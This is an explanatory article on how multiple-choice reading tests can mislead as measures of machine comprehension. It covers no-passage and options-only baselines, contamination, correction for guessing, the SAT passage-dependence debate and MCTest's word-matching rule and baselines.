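# Multiple-choice reading tests as a measure of machine comprehension: how they fail and how to build stricter ones

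## What a multiple-choice reading test is meant to measure

A multiple-choice reading test gives someone a passage, asks questions about it and offers a few possible answers to each. Examiners have used multiple-choice questions on people for over a century. In the 2010s, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, began giving reading tests of this kind to machines, and they took a high score as a sign that a program had understood the text. Researchers have since done much work to find out how the score can mislead and to write stricter tests.

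Here is an invented passage with one question.

> Nadia rowed to the island every morning to feed the lighthouse keeper's goats. On Thursday the wind tore a plank from her boat, and she spent the day on the beach with a hammer and a pot of tar. At dusk she could hear the goats bleating across the water. The keeper had been asleep since noon.

Why were the goats still hungry on Thursday evening?

- A. The keeper had sold their hay.
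- B. Nadia had no way to reach them.
- C. Nadia had forgotten what day it was.
- D. A fox had frightened them off their food.

An *item* consists of a question, called the *stem*, and its options. Option B is the *key*, or correct answer, and the other three are *distractors*, which are wrong but plausible. The passage never states the key, so a reader has to infer that the boat was Nadia's way across and that the missing plank kept it on the beach.

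### Why researchers chose the format

If a test asks for answers in the reader's own words, someone has to judge each one. For example, "her boat was broken", "she couldn't get over there" and "nobody had fed them" all answer the question about the goats. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes multiple choice as a way round this problem. A question may have many correct answers, but only one of the printed options is correct, so a computer can do the marking. This changes the task, because the system only has to tell a right answer from some wrong ones instead of producing its own.

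Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) built *MCTest*, an early test of this kind for machines, from stories for young children. They chose multiple choice because markers can grade it objectively, unlike an essay, and because writers can still ask about causes or about what would have happened otherwise. Online workers wrote and checked nearly everything, and a story with four questions cost only four dollars in total.

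The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, uses a rival format in which the system copies its answer from the passage. A computer can mark these answers too. But Gardner, Berant and colleagues point out in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* (2019) that SQuAD's design encouraged question writers to paraphrase part of the passage closely and replace a phrase with a question word, so answering mostly requires finding the right sentence. Question writers also can't use this format to ask what would have happened in different circumstances if the passage has no phrase that answers the question.

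Multiple choice is still common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets) for language models and found that 40 percent used it for at least some of their items. But the old argument that it is easier to mark has weakened. Chandak and colleagues had a second language model decide whether a free-form answer matched the reference answer. On exam questions that come without a passage, it agreed with human graders about as well as two human graders agree with each other.

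### From a score to an ability

A multiple-choice reading test counts correct choices, but people use the score to make claims about comprehension, which nobody can observe directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the test is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where testers try to measure things they cannot see, such as personality. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care much more about whether a system can do mathematics than about how it does on a mathematics benchmark. Likewise, someone who gives a model a contract to read cares more about whether it understands the contract than about its score on a reading test. Just over half of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed (53.4 percent) offered any evidence of construct validity.

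If a system chooses the key on most items of a reading test, we infer that it understood the passages, on the assumption that it could not have chosen the key otherwise. That assumption is false wherever the system can use a *shortcut*, a cue that leads to the key without the understanding that the item is supposed to test.

Researchers also disagree about what understanding consists of. Gardner and colleagues start from behaviour and hold that anyone who can correctly answer arbitrary questions about a passage understands it. They treat this ability as sufficient but not necessary, since a reader might show understanding in some other way. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, borrow from the psychology of human reading and define comprehension as building a *situation model*, a connected picture of what is going on that best explains the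 text and fits what the reader already knows. They place two levels beneath it, the wording of single sentences and the local links between statements. A question about who rowed to the island needs only the wording. The question about who had the hammer requires the reader to link "she" to Nadia, and the question about the goats comes closer to testing the situation model.

For Gardner and colleagues, the main worries are that the questions cover too little and that some can be answered through shortcuts. They trace most shortcuts to formats with a limited set of possible answers, and their strict definition of reading comprehension requires the system to produce an answer, which excludes multiple choice. Sugawara and colleagues want evidence, beyond correct answers, that the questions check the steps between reading and answering, although they do not require machines to read the way people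 do. On either view, a score that comes from shortcuts is not evidence of comprehension.

### Four ways the inference breaks

The item about the goats would no longer test reading if its wrong options were "Goats are never hungry", "The sea had turned to soup" and "The goats had eaten the lighthouse", because anyone would choose B without having seen the story. In practice, implausible distractors are seldom so obvious. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) discusses a science item that asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. A model that saw only these options correctly picked the engine, because it was the one thing that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose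 the glass bottle. Largely for this reason, guides for teachers who write such items advise keeping all the options of one kind.

A question with sensible distractors can still fail if only the key repeats words from the story. For example, the key might be "Her boat had lost a plank" and the distractors "A bridge had collapsed", "The ferry was late" and "Her brother was ill". All four are reasonable explanations of why the goats went unfed, but only the key has words that occur in the passage, so a program that counts shared words will find it without knowing that goats need food. This is the *exact-match shortcut*. Richardson and colleagues saw that even a question about a dog's name gives the answer away if only one of the four names appears in the story, and they made a rule against it.

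An item can also fail by having no single right answer. If option D were "The keeper had slept through the afternoon", a careful reader could defend it, since a keeper who was awake might have fed his own goats, but that reader would lose a mark. Such faults put the *human ceiling*, the highest score that careful readers can reach, somewhere below 100 percent. A system that scores well above the ceiling may have learned the habits of the people who wrote the items, or seen their answers. The ceiling is easy to overlook because, as Sugawara and colleagues note, most datasets settle the key by a majority vote of crowd workers, which leaves no record of the disagreement.

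The last failure can occur even when the item has no faults. Once the story of Nadia is on a web page with its answer, a language model that trains on the page can answer B from memory. This is *contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. The natural defence is a *held-out test*, whose items, and ideally passages, could not have been in the model's training data. Outsiders seldom know what a model trained on, so *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) searches the web for each item and treats a match as a warning. A match does not prove contamination, because an item can be online without having entered a given model's training data, a distinction that *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) also draws. In the *BenchMarker* audit, models tended to score higher on the items that were online and lower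 on the badly written ones. These effects can partly cancel out, so a test's average score can hide both problems.

### Taking part of the input away

Testers look for shortcuts with *partial-input tests*, which withhold something the test-taker should need. The two that matter most here measure *no-passage accuracy*, the score of a person or model given the stem and options but not the passage, and *options-only accuracy*, the score given only the options. No-passage accuracy is evidence about *passage dependence*, the degree to which only someone who has read the passage can answer an item.

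Checking whether people need the passage is simple but expensive. They answer the items without the passage and with it, and test makers compare the scores. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* describes a large field test under both conditions as the strongest check available but one that not all test makers have adopted. In a version of this check for *OKBench* (2025), an automatically generated set of questions about recent articles, annotators chose the correct answer 10 percent of the time before reading the article and every time after. The perfect score after reading matters as much as the low score before it, because it shows that the article contained the answer.

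For machines, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) sets out the usual steps. The tester decides which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model on the cut training examples and tests it on the cut test examples. With language models, testers now often skip the training and just give the model the shortened item. This is less thorough, since a model trained on thousands of options can pick up regularities that nobody would notice in one. Either way, the result is a lower bound on how well the items can be answered from that part alone, because another model might do better.

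A high score without the passage shows that many of the items did not require it, but not why. The reader may have known the facts already, or may have noticed that one option was longer or more sensible than the others. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the passages from RACE, a large collection of school exam questions, and found that multiple-choice accuracy fell by only 43 percent.

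Testing a model on the options alone helps to separate those explanations, because the model can apply less of its knowledge without the stem. If it does well without the passage but no better than chance on the options alone, it was getting help from the stem. Success on the options alone usually suggests that the distractors are flawed, but not always. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a soda can listed with styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might reason that the question was probably about recycling and that only the can qualifies. Both routes earn the same score, although in the second the model has reconstructed the question and answered it.

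People most often misread partial-input tests when the scores are low. Feng and colleagues built a dataset in which two code words, one in each half of the input, together gave away the answer. A model that saw only one half scored at chance, but a model that saw both could score 100 percent by reading the code. They then found a milder case in a real dataset of sentence pairs, where a model must say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence got 70.1 percent right. Adding only the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6 percent, which means the model solved about 15 percent of the items that had looked safe because the first model got them wrong. In one of these items the added noun was "camera", which a person would not think contradicts a sentence about a crying boy.

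Reading tests commonly have a fault that partial-input tests can miss. The exact-match shortcut works by comparing the options with the passage, so a test that removes the passage cannot detect it. The item about the lost plank could pass both partial-input tests, yet a program that counts words could still answer it correctly. Detecting the shortcut takes a separate check, such as running that program.

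### The arithmetic of guessing

Someone who guesses blindly among four options will get, on average, 25 of 100 items right. The standard deviation is about 4.3 items, so a blind guesser could plausibly get 31 right. On 10,000 items, the standard deviation is less than half a percentage point, and a score of 31 percent could hardly be luck.

Few readers are entirely blind, however, even without the passage. Suppose a reader can rule out two of the four options on 40 items in 100 and has no idea about the other 60. If she guesses among whatever is left, she expects

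60 × 1/4 + 40 × 1/2 = 15 + 20 = 35.

She is ten points above chance and does not know the answer to a single item.

To turn a no-passage score into a share of items that give themselves away, one needs a model of how people guess. The simplest is all-or-nothing. On a share *g* of the items the reader knows the answer without the passage, and on all the others she guesses at random. With *c* for chance (0.25 for four options), her expected no-passage accuracy is *a* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*c*, which rearranges to

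*g* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) use the same model for medical and dental exams with five options per question. They note that it doesn't account for partial knowledge or for test-takers ruling out options. The model also assumes that random guesses are spread evenly across all the options and that the reader answers every item.

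The formula's assumption about partial knowledge fails for the reader with 35 correct. The formula gives her *g* = 0.10/0.75, or about 0.13, as though she knew the answers to 13 items and nothing about the other 87. She actually knew none of the answers outright but had partial knowledge of 40 items. Teachers call the same calculation the correction for guessing. On a four-option test it subtracts a third of a mark for each wrong answer, which again gives about 13 (35 − 65/3). Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, warns that a corrected score does not estimate what the examinee would have got if guessing had been impossible. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know or guess at random "usually totally implausible".

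The formula can also err in the other direction. A good distractor attracts people who have not read the passage. If many of them suppose that a fox must have been at the goats, they will choose D more than one time in four, *a* will drop below *c*, and *g* will be negative, which is impossible for a share of items answerable without the passage. The value of *g* also depends on the reader as well as the test, since someone who knows more about boats and goats will get a higher value from the same items. It is a rough index, so anyone who reports it should also give *a* and *c*.

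## The SAT reading section answered without its passages

American colleges use the SAT to help choose students. The College Board owns the test, and in the 1990s the Educational Testing Service (ETS) wrote the questions and did much of the research on them. The reading section at that time consisted of passages, each with several questions. Every question had five options, so random guessing would get 20 percent right on average.

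In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues gave college students the SAT's reading questions without the passages. This kind of check dates from at least the 1970s. Sorrells and Britton, in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill* (1997), credit Pyrczak (1972) and Tuinman (1973) with showing that people can often answer comprehension questions without the passage. Tuinman examined five major reading tests for what he called "passage dependency". Katz and colleagues applied the check to a test that helped decide who went to which college, and Science News soon reported their result to general readers in *Doubts Raised about SAT's Reading Test* (1990).

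### Scores without the passages

Katz and colleagues ran two experiments with 197 students in all, and students who answered without the passages scored well above chance. Those who did best also tended to have high scores on the verbal half of the SAT. Items that were hard without the passage tended to be hard for ordinary test takers too. The researchers measured difficulty for ordinary test takers with an ETS statistic called *equated delta*, which is 13 for an item that half of a standard group gets right and higher for harder items.

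Much of the argument rested on these correlations. If the items measured only how well people understood the passages, people without the passages should have had to guess, and guessing would not rank people or items in the same order as the real test. Katz and colleagues concluded that performance depended substantially on "factors having nothing to do with understanding the passages".

The correlations don't establish that conclusion. People who read well also tend to know many words and reason well about them, so a correlation with verbal scores would appear even if the students were using some of the same skills they use in reading. The correlation rules out luck, but it doesn't show whether the skills they used were irrelevant to comprehension.

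FairTest, a group that campaigns against misuse of standardised tests, gives figures from a 1994 follow-up by Katz and Lautenschlager in its *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002). College students without the passages correctly answered 36 percent of the items from the old SAT and 43 percent of those from the revised version, which the College Board introduced that year. Under the all-or-nothing formula, with *c* at 0.20, they would get these scores if they knew the answers to 20 percent of the old items and 29 percent of the new ones and guessed at the rest. Katz and Lautenschlager judged the SAT's reading items invalid. That is a strong conclusion, since students without the passages still got more than half of the items wrong.

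### What makes an item hard

Freedle and Kostin, two researchers at ETS, defended the test by studying why some items are harder than others. In *The Prediction of SAT Reading Comprehension Item Difficulty for Expository Prose Passages* (1991), they examined how well one can predict the difficulty of SAT reading items that ask for a passage's main idea, an inference or something the passage states outright. They replied directly to Katz and colleagues in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994).

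In their reply, Freedle and Kostin described reading items from the SAT and other admissions tests using 65 features, 46 of the passage and 19 of the question. To predict how difficult each item was, they used stepwise regression, which adds features to a formula one at a time and keeps those that improve its predictions. The passage features explained a substantial part of the variation in difficulty among the items, and in some analyses more than half of it, while the question features explained little. Freedle and Kostin reasoned that students must have been using the passages, because otherwise features of the passages would not predict which items students get wrong. They thought it unlikely that people taking the real test answer without reading, even if they could.

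Some of Sorrells and Britton's predictors are poor evidence of comprehension, however. They report that eight features made a significant difference and that only one belonged to the question alone. The other seven described the text or its overlap with the item, such as words that the options share with the passage. A student who picks the option with the most words from the passage is using the passage, but only to find exact word matches.

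In *The SAT Reading Task in Question* (1995), Katz and Lautenschlager pointed out that some answer options were more plausible than others. Sorrells and Britton reported that students without the passage chose the correct answer more often than any distractor on more than 60 percent of the items. If all five options had been equally attractive, the correct answer would have been the most popular on only about 20 percent of the items.

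The regression had another weakness, since a feature of the passage can predict difficulty even among people who never see it. This is because dense passages on unfamiliar subjects tend to produce dense questions on those subjects. Katz and Lautenschlager (2001), in *The Contribution of Passage and No-Passage Factors to Item Performance*, separated the effects of passage and no-passage factors by experiment. In their analysis, factors that operate without the passage explained up to three quarters of the systematic variance in difficulty and more than half of the total variance.

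This does not decisively answer Freedle and Kostin, because variance in item difficulty doesn't show whether students read the passages. Suppose that students without the passage get three items right 20, 35 and 50 percent of the time, and students with it get them right 60, 75 and 90 percent of the time. The scores without the passage perfectly predict the scores with it, so no-passage factors account for all of the variance, yet the passage adds 40 percentage points to every item. The regressions on both sides explain why one item is harder than another, and most of those differences could come from the questions even if scores depended heavily on reading.

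### Clues from neighbouring questions

Suppose the story of Nadia and the goats came with a second question, "Where did Nadia get the tar to mend her boat?" Someone who had never seen the story could learn from this question that the boat was damaged, then work out why nobody had fed the goats. The old SAT asked several questions about each passage, so test-takers had many chances to use one question to answer another.

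In the ETS study *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools sets of questions like those planned for the revised test, without the passages. The students then filled in a questionnaire about how they had chosen their answers. Most often they had looked for answers consistent with the other questions, or had used all the questions and options in a set to reconstruct the main theme of the missing passage. These two strategies also worked better than the others. Powers and Wilson-Leung (1995) published the work in a journal as *Answering the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions without the Passages*.

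*Testing Column* (Viadero, 1994), in the newspaper *Education Week*, reports a comparison of 350 high school juniors who had no passages with 10,000 students who had taken the new test in trials. The juniors beat chance but did worse than the students with passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some items. That is a small advantage for having the text that the question is about. The comparison probably understates the advantage, though, because the juniors were verbally able students who would presumably have outscored the larger group if they had also had the passages.

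Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, centred their defence on these clues. They reanalysed earlier data, added some of their own, and found that people without the passage guessed better when there were more questions about it. The correlation between an item's score without the passage and its score with it also rose with the number of questions. They took this to mean that people look for a coherent theme with or without the passage, and that the experiments exaggerate how guessable the items are, because people without the passage have to piece a theme together from the questions. They concluded that the SAT reading test was "probably" consistent with a construct-valid one.

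Katz had already tested part of this. According to FairTest, in 1991 he and two colleagues shuffled the questions so that students could not easily combine information from questions on the same passage. Scores did not fall significantly and stayed above chance. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Sorrells and Britton cite Katz's group for an estimate that one SAT item in four gives help with another, so shuffling would leave most items as guessable as before. Students without help from neighbouring questions could still use the plausibility of the options, or what Katz and his colleagues called the cultural knowledge that item writers share with the people they test.

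Whether reconstructing a theme from the questions counts as reading depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Powers and Wilson considered this strategy closer to what the test was meant to measure than the others. When Powers (1995) went back to the data to look for differences between boys and girls, he renamed the exercise in his title, *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task*. A college that wants students who are good with words has little reason to object if the test rewards this skill. But a correct answer is not reliable evidence that a student understood the passage, because the student may have understood only the questions.

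The College Board has since removed these clues, though for other reasons. According to Patterson, Ulrich and colleagues (2026), in *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?*, the last paper version had nine passages with several questions each. The digital version, which reached American students in 2024, has 54 short passages with one question each, a format the College Board chose because it suits adaptive testing on many devices. The researchers, who work for the College Board, found that students' combined reading and writing scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.87 among nearly 90,000 students who took the paper test and then the digital one, compared with 0.89 among students who took the paper test twice. If many students had been earning marks from neighbouring questions by a skill unrelated to reading, the change should have reshuffled their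 scores more than this. It would not have done so if the students who used the clues well were also the better readers, as Freedle and Kostin supposed.

### Whether people can guess and whether they do

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Katz's experiments tested whether people can answer an item without the passage. Freedle and Kostin were defending the scores of people who have the passage, and the main question for those scores is whether these people actually rely on it.

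Students at several levels beat chance on the old SAT and on its replacement, and both ETS's researchers and their critics accepted this. In a 1999 repeat, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, students took two parallel forms of the revised test, with and without the passages. Those without the passages again did much better than chance, their scores again correlated strongly with verbal SAT scores, and the analysis classed more than 60 percent of the items as flawed. If "flawed" means what it seems to have meant in 1995, that people without the passage lean towards the key, then an item could be classed as flawed when 30 percent of them choose the key and the rest are spread over four distractors. Most people would still need the passage to answer such an item. Machine benchmarks also vary in how guessable they are. In *STARC* (2020), a language model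 without the passages scored 47.1 percent on RACE and 37.2 percent on OneStopQA, a test built to resist guessing. Researchers now argue about models that see only the options much as they once argued about students.

Katz's experiments could not settle the second point, because his students did not have the passages. Daneman and Hannon (2001) addressed it by comparing test-taking strategies that relied more or less on reading the passages. They also measured each person's working memory span, roughly how much someone can keep in mind while processing something else. Span is a well-established predictor of reading comprehension, and it predicted SAT performance as long as people read at least some of the passage. Daneman and Hannon concluded that the test does draw on comprehension under this condition. This is better evidence than the regressions, because the people tested had the passages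 and the study varied how much they read. It supports Freedle and Kostin's view of what the scores mean when people read the passages, but it doesn't show how many test takers do.

Freedle and Kostin had also suggested checking whether people who score well come away with a coherent picture of the text. Sorrells and Britton did something close to this with 347 Air Force recruits, who read 16 passages, half from the SAT and half from the armed forces' entrance test. The recruits answered the multiple-choice questions and took a second test of how they related the main terms in each passage, which the researchers marked against the judgements of two experts. The two tests measured very similar things, which is mildly reassuring, although a recruit who already knew the subject could have done well on both. The experts got only 82.9 percent of the SAT questions right even with the passages in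 front of them, so the highest score people could reach on these questions may have been well below 100 percent.

After finishing, half of Powers and Wilson's students said that skipping the passages might help if time was short, but most advised reading them. Going straight to the questions may not save much effort. *Examining Eye Movements of Elementary Students During Reading Comprehension Assessment* (Zawoyski, 2017) tracked the eyes of 84 children aged about eight to ten and found that reading the questions first was generally less efficient than starting with the passage.

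*The Cognitively Complex Thinking Required by Select Digital SAT Suite Questions* (Patterson, 2024) reports a more recent College Board study, in which 26 high school students thought aloud while answering 20 reading and writing questions. The researchers had listed in advance the behaviours that each type of question ought to require, and they counted how often a student answered correctly without showing all of them. This happened at most five times on any question and 32 times in total, an average of fewer than two students per question. The researchers took the low counts as a sign that students had not found a way round the skill being tested.

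These students had little reason to guess, however, because they were explaining their thinking to an interviewer and had about 90 minutes for 20 questions, whereas the real test allows an average of 71 seconds per question. *The Cognitively Complex Thinking Required by Select SAT Suite Questions* (Patterson, 2025) describes a similar study of 15 students with dyslexia, with less clear results. On five of its 15 reading and writing questions, more than three in ten of the students who answered correctly did not show all the intended behaviours. The numbers are small, and some of these students may have done the intended thinking without saying it. But reading is unusually laborious for them, so they have more to gain than most from finding the answer another way.

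On the second point, then, the evidence supports the test's defenders, though not everything they claimed. People who have the passage and enough time mostly use it, and their scores then reflect how well they read. But none of these studies took place in a real, timed sitting, where the temptation to guess is strongest. Students can also combine reading with guessing. A hurried student may follow half of a passage, use it to rule out two options and pick the most sensible of the other three. If the correct answer stands out as the most sensible option, that student earns the same mark as one who understood the whole passage.

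## MCTest and the rule against matching the story's words

The students in the SAT experiments guessed well because they knew a lot about the world and about tests. Computer programs in 2013 knew far less, but they could find a word in a text instantly. When Richardson and two colleagues at Microsoft built MCTest, they tried to keep programs from answering questions by using outside knowledge or matching words.

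### Writing the stories

The researchers hired writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each writer made up a story of 150 to 300 words for a grade-school child, on any subject, and wrote four questions about it with four answer options each. The task paid $2.50 and typically took a little over 20 minutes.

The stories had to be fiction so that a program couldn't look up the answers elsewhere. A program can find out where the Taj Mahal is without reading a passage about it, but it can't find out what an imaginary turtle ate in a grocery store without reading the story.

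The writers also had to use simple words. The software compared each word with a list of about 8,000 that a seven-year-old probably knows, marked any others in red and rejected the story until the writer replaced them. Capitalised words were exempt, so writers could use any names they liked. The limit kept politics, technology and other specialised subjects out of the stories, so a program's wrong answer was more likely to come from failing to follow the story than from lacking some fact about the world.

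Writers had to include at least two questions, out of four, that needed more than one sentence of the story to answer. Word matching works best when a single sentence contains both the question's words and the answer. This is the case for the question about who rowed to the island, but not for the one about the hungry goats. Richardson and colleagues pointed out that reading tests for people generally avoid questions that one sentence can answer. But they relied on the writers to say which questions needed several sentences, and the software checked only that the writers had marked two. Wang, Bansal and colleagues, in *Machine Comprehension with Syntax, Frames, and Semantics*, later inspected these labels and found some unreliable.

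### The dog's name

MCTest's instructions asked for "reasonable" wrong answers that used words from the story, so that a test-taker could not answer a question about a dog's name, for example, just by picking the only name that appeared in the story.

For their first set, the 160 stories of MC160, the researchers gave writers this advice and then corrected the stories by hand. For the second set, the 500 stories of MC500, they built a check into the software that required at least two distractors to appear in the story if the key did. An option counted as appearing if the story contained at least half of its words, ignoring word endings and common words such as "the" and "of".

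The researchers rounded the half down, so a three-word option needed only one matching word. Taken literally, the formula fails on the dog question, because half of one word rounds down to zero and every one-word option would count as appearing. The software presumably required at least one match.

The rule put no conditions on the distractors if the correct answer did not appear in the story. The researchers wanted to keep good questions whose answers the story never states, such as how many candies a girl ate in total. Writers who thought the check was mistaken could bypass it by adding a special term to an option.

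One MC500 story is about James, a turtle who makes trouble in a grocery store and a restaurant. A question asks what he pulled off the shelves in the store, and the options are pudding (the correct answer), fries, food and splinters. Because the story mentions pudding, the rule requires it to mention at least two of the other options. James orders fries, empties the food out of a freezer and gets a splinter, so all three wrong options appear and the question passes. A program that only checks which options occur in the story can do no better than guess on this question.

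But pudding is the only option in the same sentence as the grocery store and the shelves. The rule doesn't cover where in the story a word occurs, so a program that picks the option nearest to the question's words will still find the correct answer.

Another question about James passes the check but can be answered without reading the story. It asks for the turtle's name and offers Fries, Pudding, James and Jane. All four words are in the story, and the writer may have picked the two foods for that reason. But the other three questions call him James, so someone could get the answer from those questions, as students did on the SAT.

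The rule also leaves some advantage to a program that only checks which options appear in the story. If the key and exactly two distractors appear, the program can discard the fourth option and guess among three, which raises its chances from 25 to 33 percent. If the key does not appear, all three distractors may, and then the missing option is the right one. Smith, Greco and colleagues (2015), in *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test*, found that a program could answer some negative questions, such as which food someone did not eat, by choosing the option that never occurs in the story.

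### Counting words through a window

Richardson and colleagues also wrote a simple program as a baseline, a score for better systems to beat. It slides a window along the story, looking for the stretch that best matches the question together with one of its options. Suppose that this sentence about Nadia is the whole story:

> On Thursday the wind tore a plank from her boat, and she spent the day on the beach with a hammer and a pot of tar.

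The question is "What did the wind tear from the boat?" and the options are "plank", "hammer", "pot" and "goat". The item satisfies the rule because the correct answer and two distractors appear in the story.

1. It puts the words of the question and one option into a single set. With "plank", the set has eight different words: what, did, the, wind, tear, from, boat and plank.
2. It gives each word in the story a weight of log(1 + 1/*n*), where *n* is the number of times the word occurs there. "Wind" occurs once and gets 0.69. "The" occurs three times and gets 0.29, so common words count for less.
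3. It takes a window as long as the set, here eight words, and moves it through the story one word at a time. At each position it adds up the weights of the words in the window that are also in the set.
4. It keeps the highest total as the option's score, then does the same for the other options and chooses the option with the highest score.

The best window for "plank" is "the wind tore a plank from her boat". It contains "the" and four rarer words from the set, so the score is 0.29 + 4 × 0.69 = 3.05. The same window is the best one for "hammer", but it doesn't contain that word, so the score is 0.29 + 3 × 0.69 = 2.36. "Pot" and "goat" also get 2.36, so the program correctly chooses the plank without connecting "tear" with "tore".

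A window this short misses links between words that are far apart, so the researchers added a measure of distance. For each content word of the question that occurs in the story, the program finds the distance to the nearest word from the option. It averages these distances, divides the average by the length of the story and subtracts the result from the window score.

The person named closest to a verb is often not the one who did the action. *A Parallel-Hierarchical Model for Machine Comprehension on Sparse Data* (Trischler, Ye and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a sentence in which Jenny, Mrs. Mustard's helper, calls the police. When the question is who called the police, a sliding window picks Mrs. Mustard, whose name is nearer to the verb.

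Even so, the baseline did well. The sliding window alone scored 58.3 percent on MC160's test questions and 54.3 percent on MC500's, and with the distance measure it scored 68.0 and 59.9 percent. The test's results page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, gives these figures, which are about two or three points higher than those published in 2013, mainly because the researchers now gave partial credit for ties instead of breaking them at random. Crowd workers got 97.7 percent on MC160 and 96.9 percent on MC500, although the researchers had first removed the 4 percent of workers who scored below 80.

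So a program without any information about boats or turtles could answer six in ten MC500 questions correctly, even with the rule in force. Writing questions that required several sentences didn't prevent this either. In the 2013 figures for all 2,000 MC500 questions, the baseline with the distance measure correctly answered 60.4 percent of the one-sentence questions and 55.5 percent of the multi-sentence questions.

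### What the more elaborate systems added

Smith and colleagues took word matching further. Their program adds up the scores from windows of every length from 2 to 30 words, so it rewards both tight phrases and looser clusters of matching words. It treats words with the same stem as one word, and for some kinds of question it replaces pronouns with the names they stand for. For negative questions it reverses the scoring, so an option loses points for matching the story.

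They also combined this program with an existing system for *textual entailment*, the task of judging whether one text implies another. Richardson and colleagues had tried the entailment system by itself, turning each question and answer option into a statement and checking which statement the story implied. It scored 57.9 percent on MC160 and 55.0 percent on MC500, lower than the baseline that counted words and distances, but adding it to a word-matching program raised that program's score.

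Other researchers built systems that analysed the language more deeply. Narasimhan and Barzilay (2015), in *Machine Comprehension with Discourse Relations*, trained a system to find pairs of sentences linked by cause, time or explanation. Wang and colleagues used the grammar of each sentence and the roles that people and things play in an event. Trischler and colleagues built a neural network that compares the story with the question and options at several scales, from single words to groups of sentences.

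| System | MC160 (%) | MC500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window (Richardson and colleagues) | 58.3 | 54.3 |
| Sliding window with distance (Richardson and colleagues) | 68.0 | 59.9 |
| Word matching (Smith and colleagues) | 72.2 | 62.7 |
| Word matching with entailment (Smith and colleagues) | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Links between sentences (Narasimhan and Barzilay) | 73.2 | 63.8 |
| Grammar and roles (Wang and colleagues) | 75.3 | 69.9 |
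| Neural network (Trischler and colleagues) | 74.6 | 71.0 |

The MC160 test has only 240 questions, so a score near 70 percent has a standard error of about three points, and the differences among the best systems there mean little. MC500 has 600 test questions, which lowers the standard error to about two points. The best systems clearly beat pure word matching on MC500, by seven or eight points, but word matching came within about a point of the system that modelled links between sentences. Progress after that was slow. In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested BERT, a much larger language model that Google released in 2018, and it scored 69.3 percent on MC500.

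The more elaborate systems also depended heavily on word matching. Wang and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time and tested it on a mixture of questions from both sets. Its accuracy fell from 69.9 percent to 67.6 without the grammatical features, to 67.9 without the features for roles, and to 54.2 without the word-overlap and distance features together. They concluded that surface similarity was enough for "a large portion of questions". Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) give one reason word matching works so well in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* The average MCTest story has 18 sentences, but in a third of the questions the answer lies in the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

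Removing sentence-level word matching from Trischler and colleagues' network lowered its accuracy on MC500 from 71.0 to 64.3 percent, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. For questions that need several sentences, the network joined neighbouring sentences and matched against the result. The researchers did not count this as reasoning, and they judged MCTest too simple for a program to learn true reasoning from. About one in ten of the network's errors came from questions about quantity and another one in ten from questions about the order of events, and it had no means of handling either kind.

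MCTest was also too small for most neural networks of the time, since MC500 has only 1,200 training questions. Trischler and colleagues list three other neural networks that scored between 41.9 and 52.9 percent on it, all below the plain sliding window. A low score was therefore weak evidence that the questions required understanding.

Smith and colleagues broke down their results by type of question, and "why" questions, which sound as though they need reasoning, were among the easiest. Their combined system got 81 percent of those in the MC500 test right, though there were only 62. It got only 48 percent of questions involving numbers right, and 34 percent of negative questions. In one MC500 story, a zoo worker mistakes a hairy sailor named Pauly for an escaped monkey. A question asks why Pauly felt he didn't belong in the monkey cage, and the key is "Because he wasn't a monkey". The story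 gives that reason in almost the same words as the question and key. The distractors mention a zoo worker, falling asleep and being hairy, all of which are in the story, so the item satisfies the rule.

### Why MC500 was harder

Every system in the table scored lower on MC500 than on MC160. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the rule, and the scores partly support this explanation. If the rule made word matching in particular less useful, the systems that relied on it most should have lost the most. Smith and colleagues' word-matching program lost 9.5 points and the baseline with distance lost 8, while Wang and colleagues' system lost 5 and the neural network less than 4. The plain sliding window doesn't fit this pattern, since it lost only 4.

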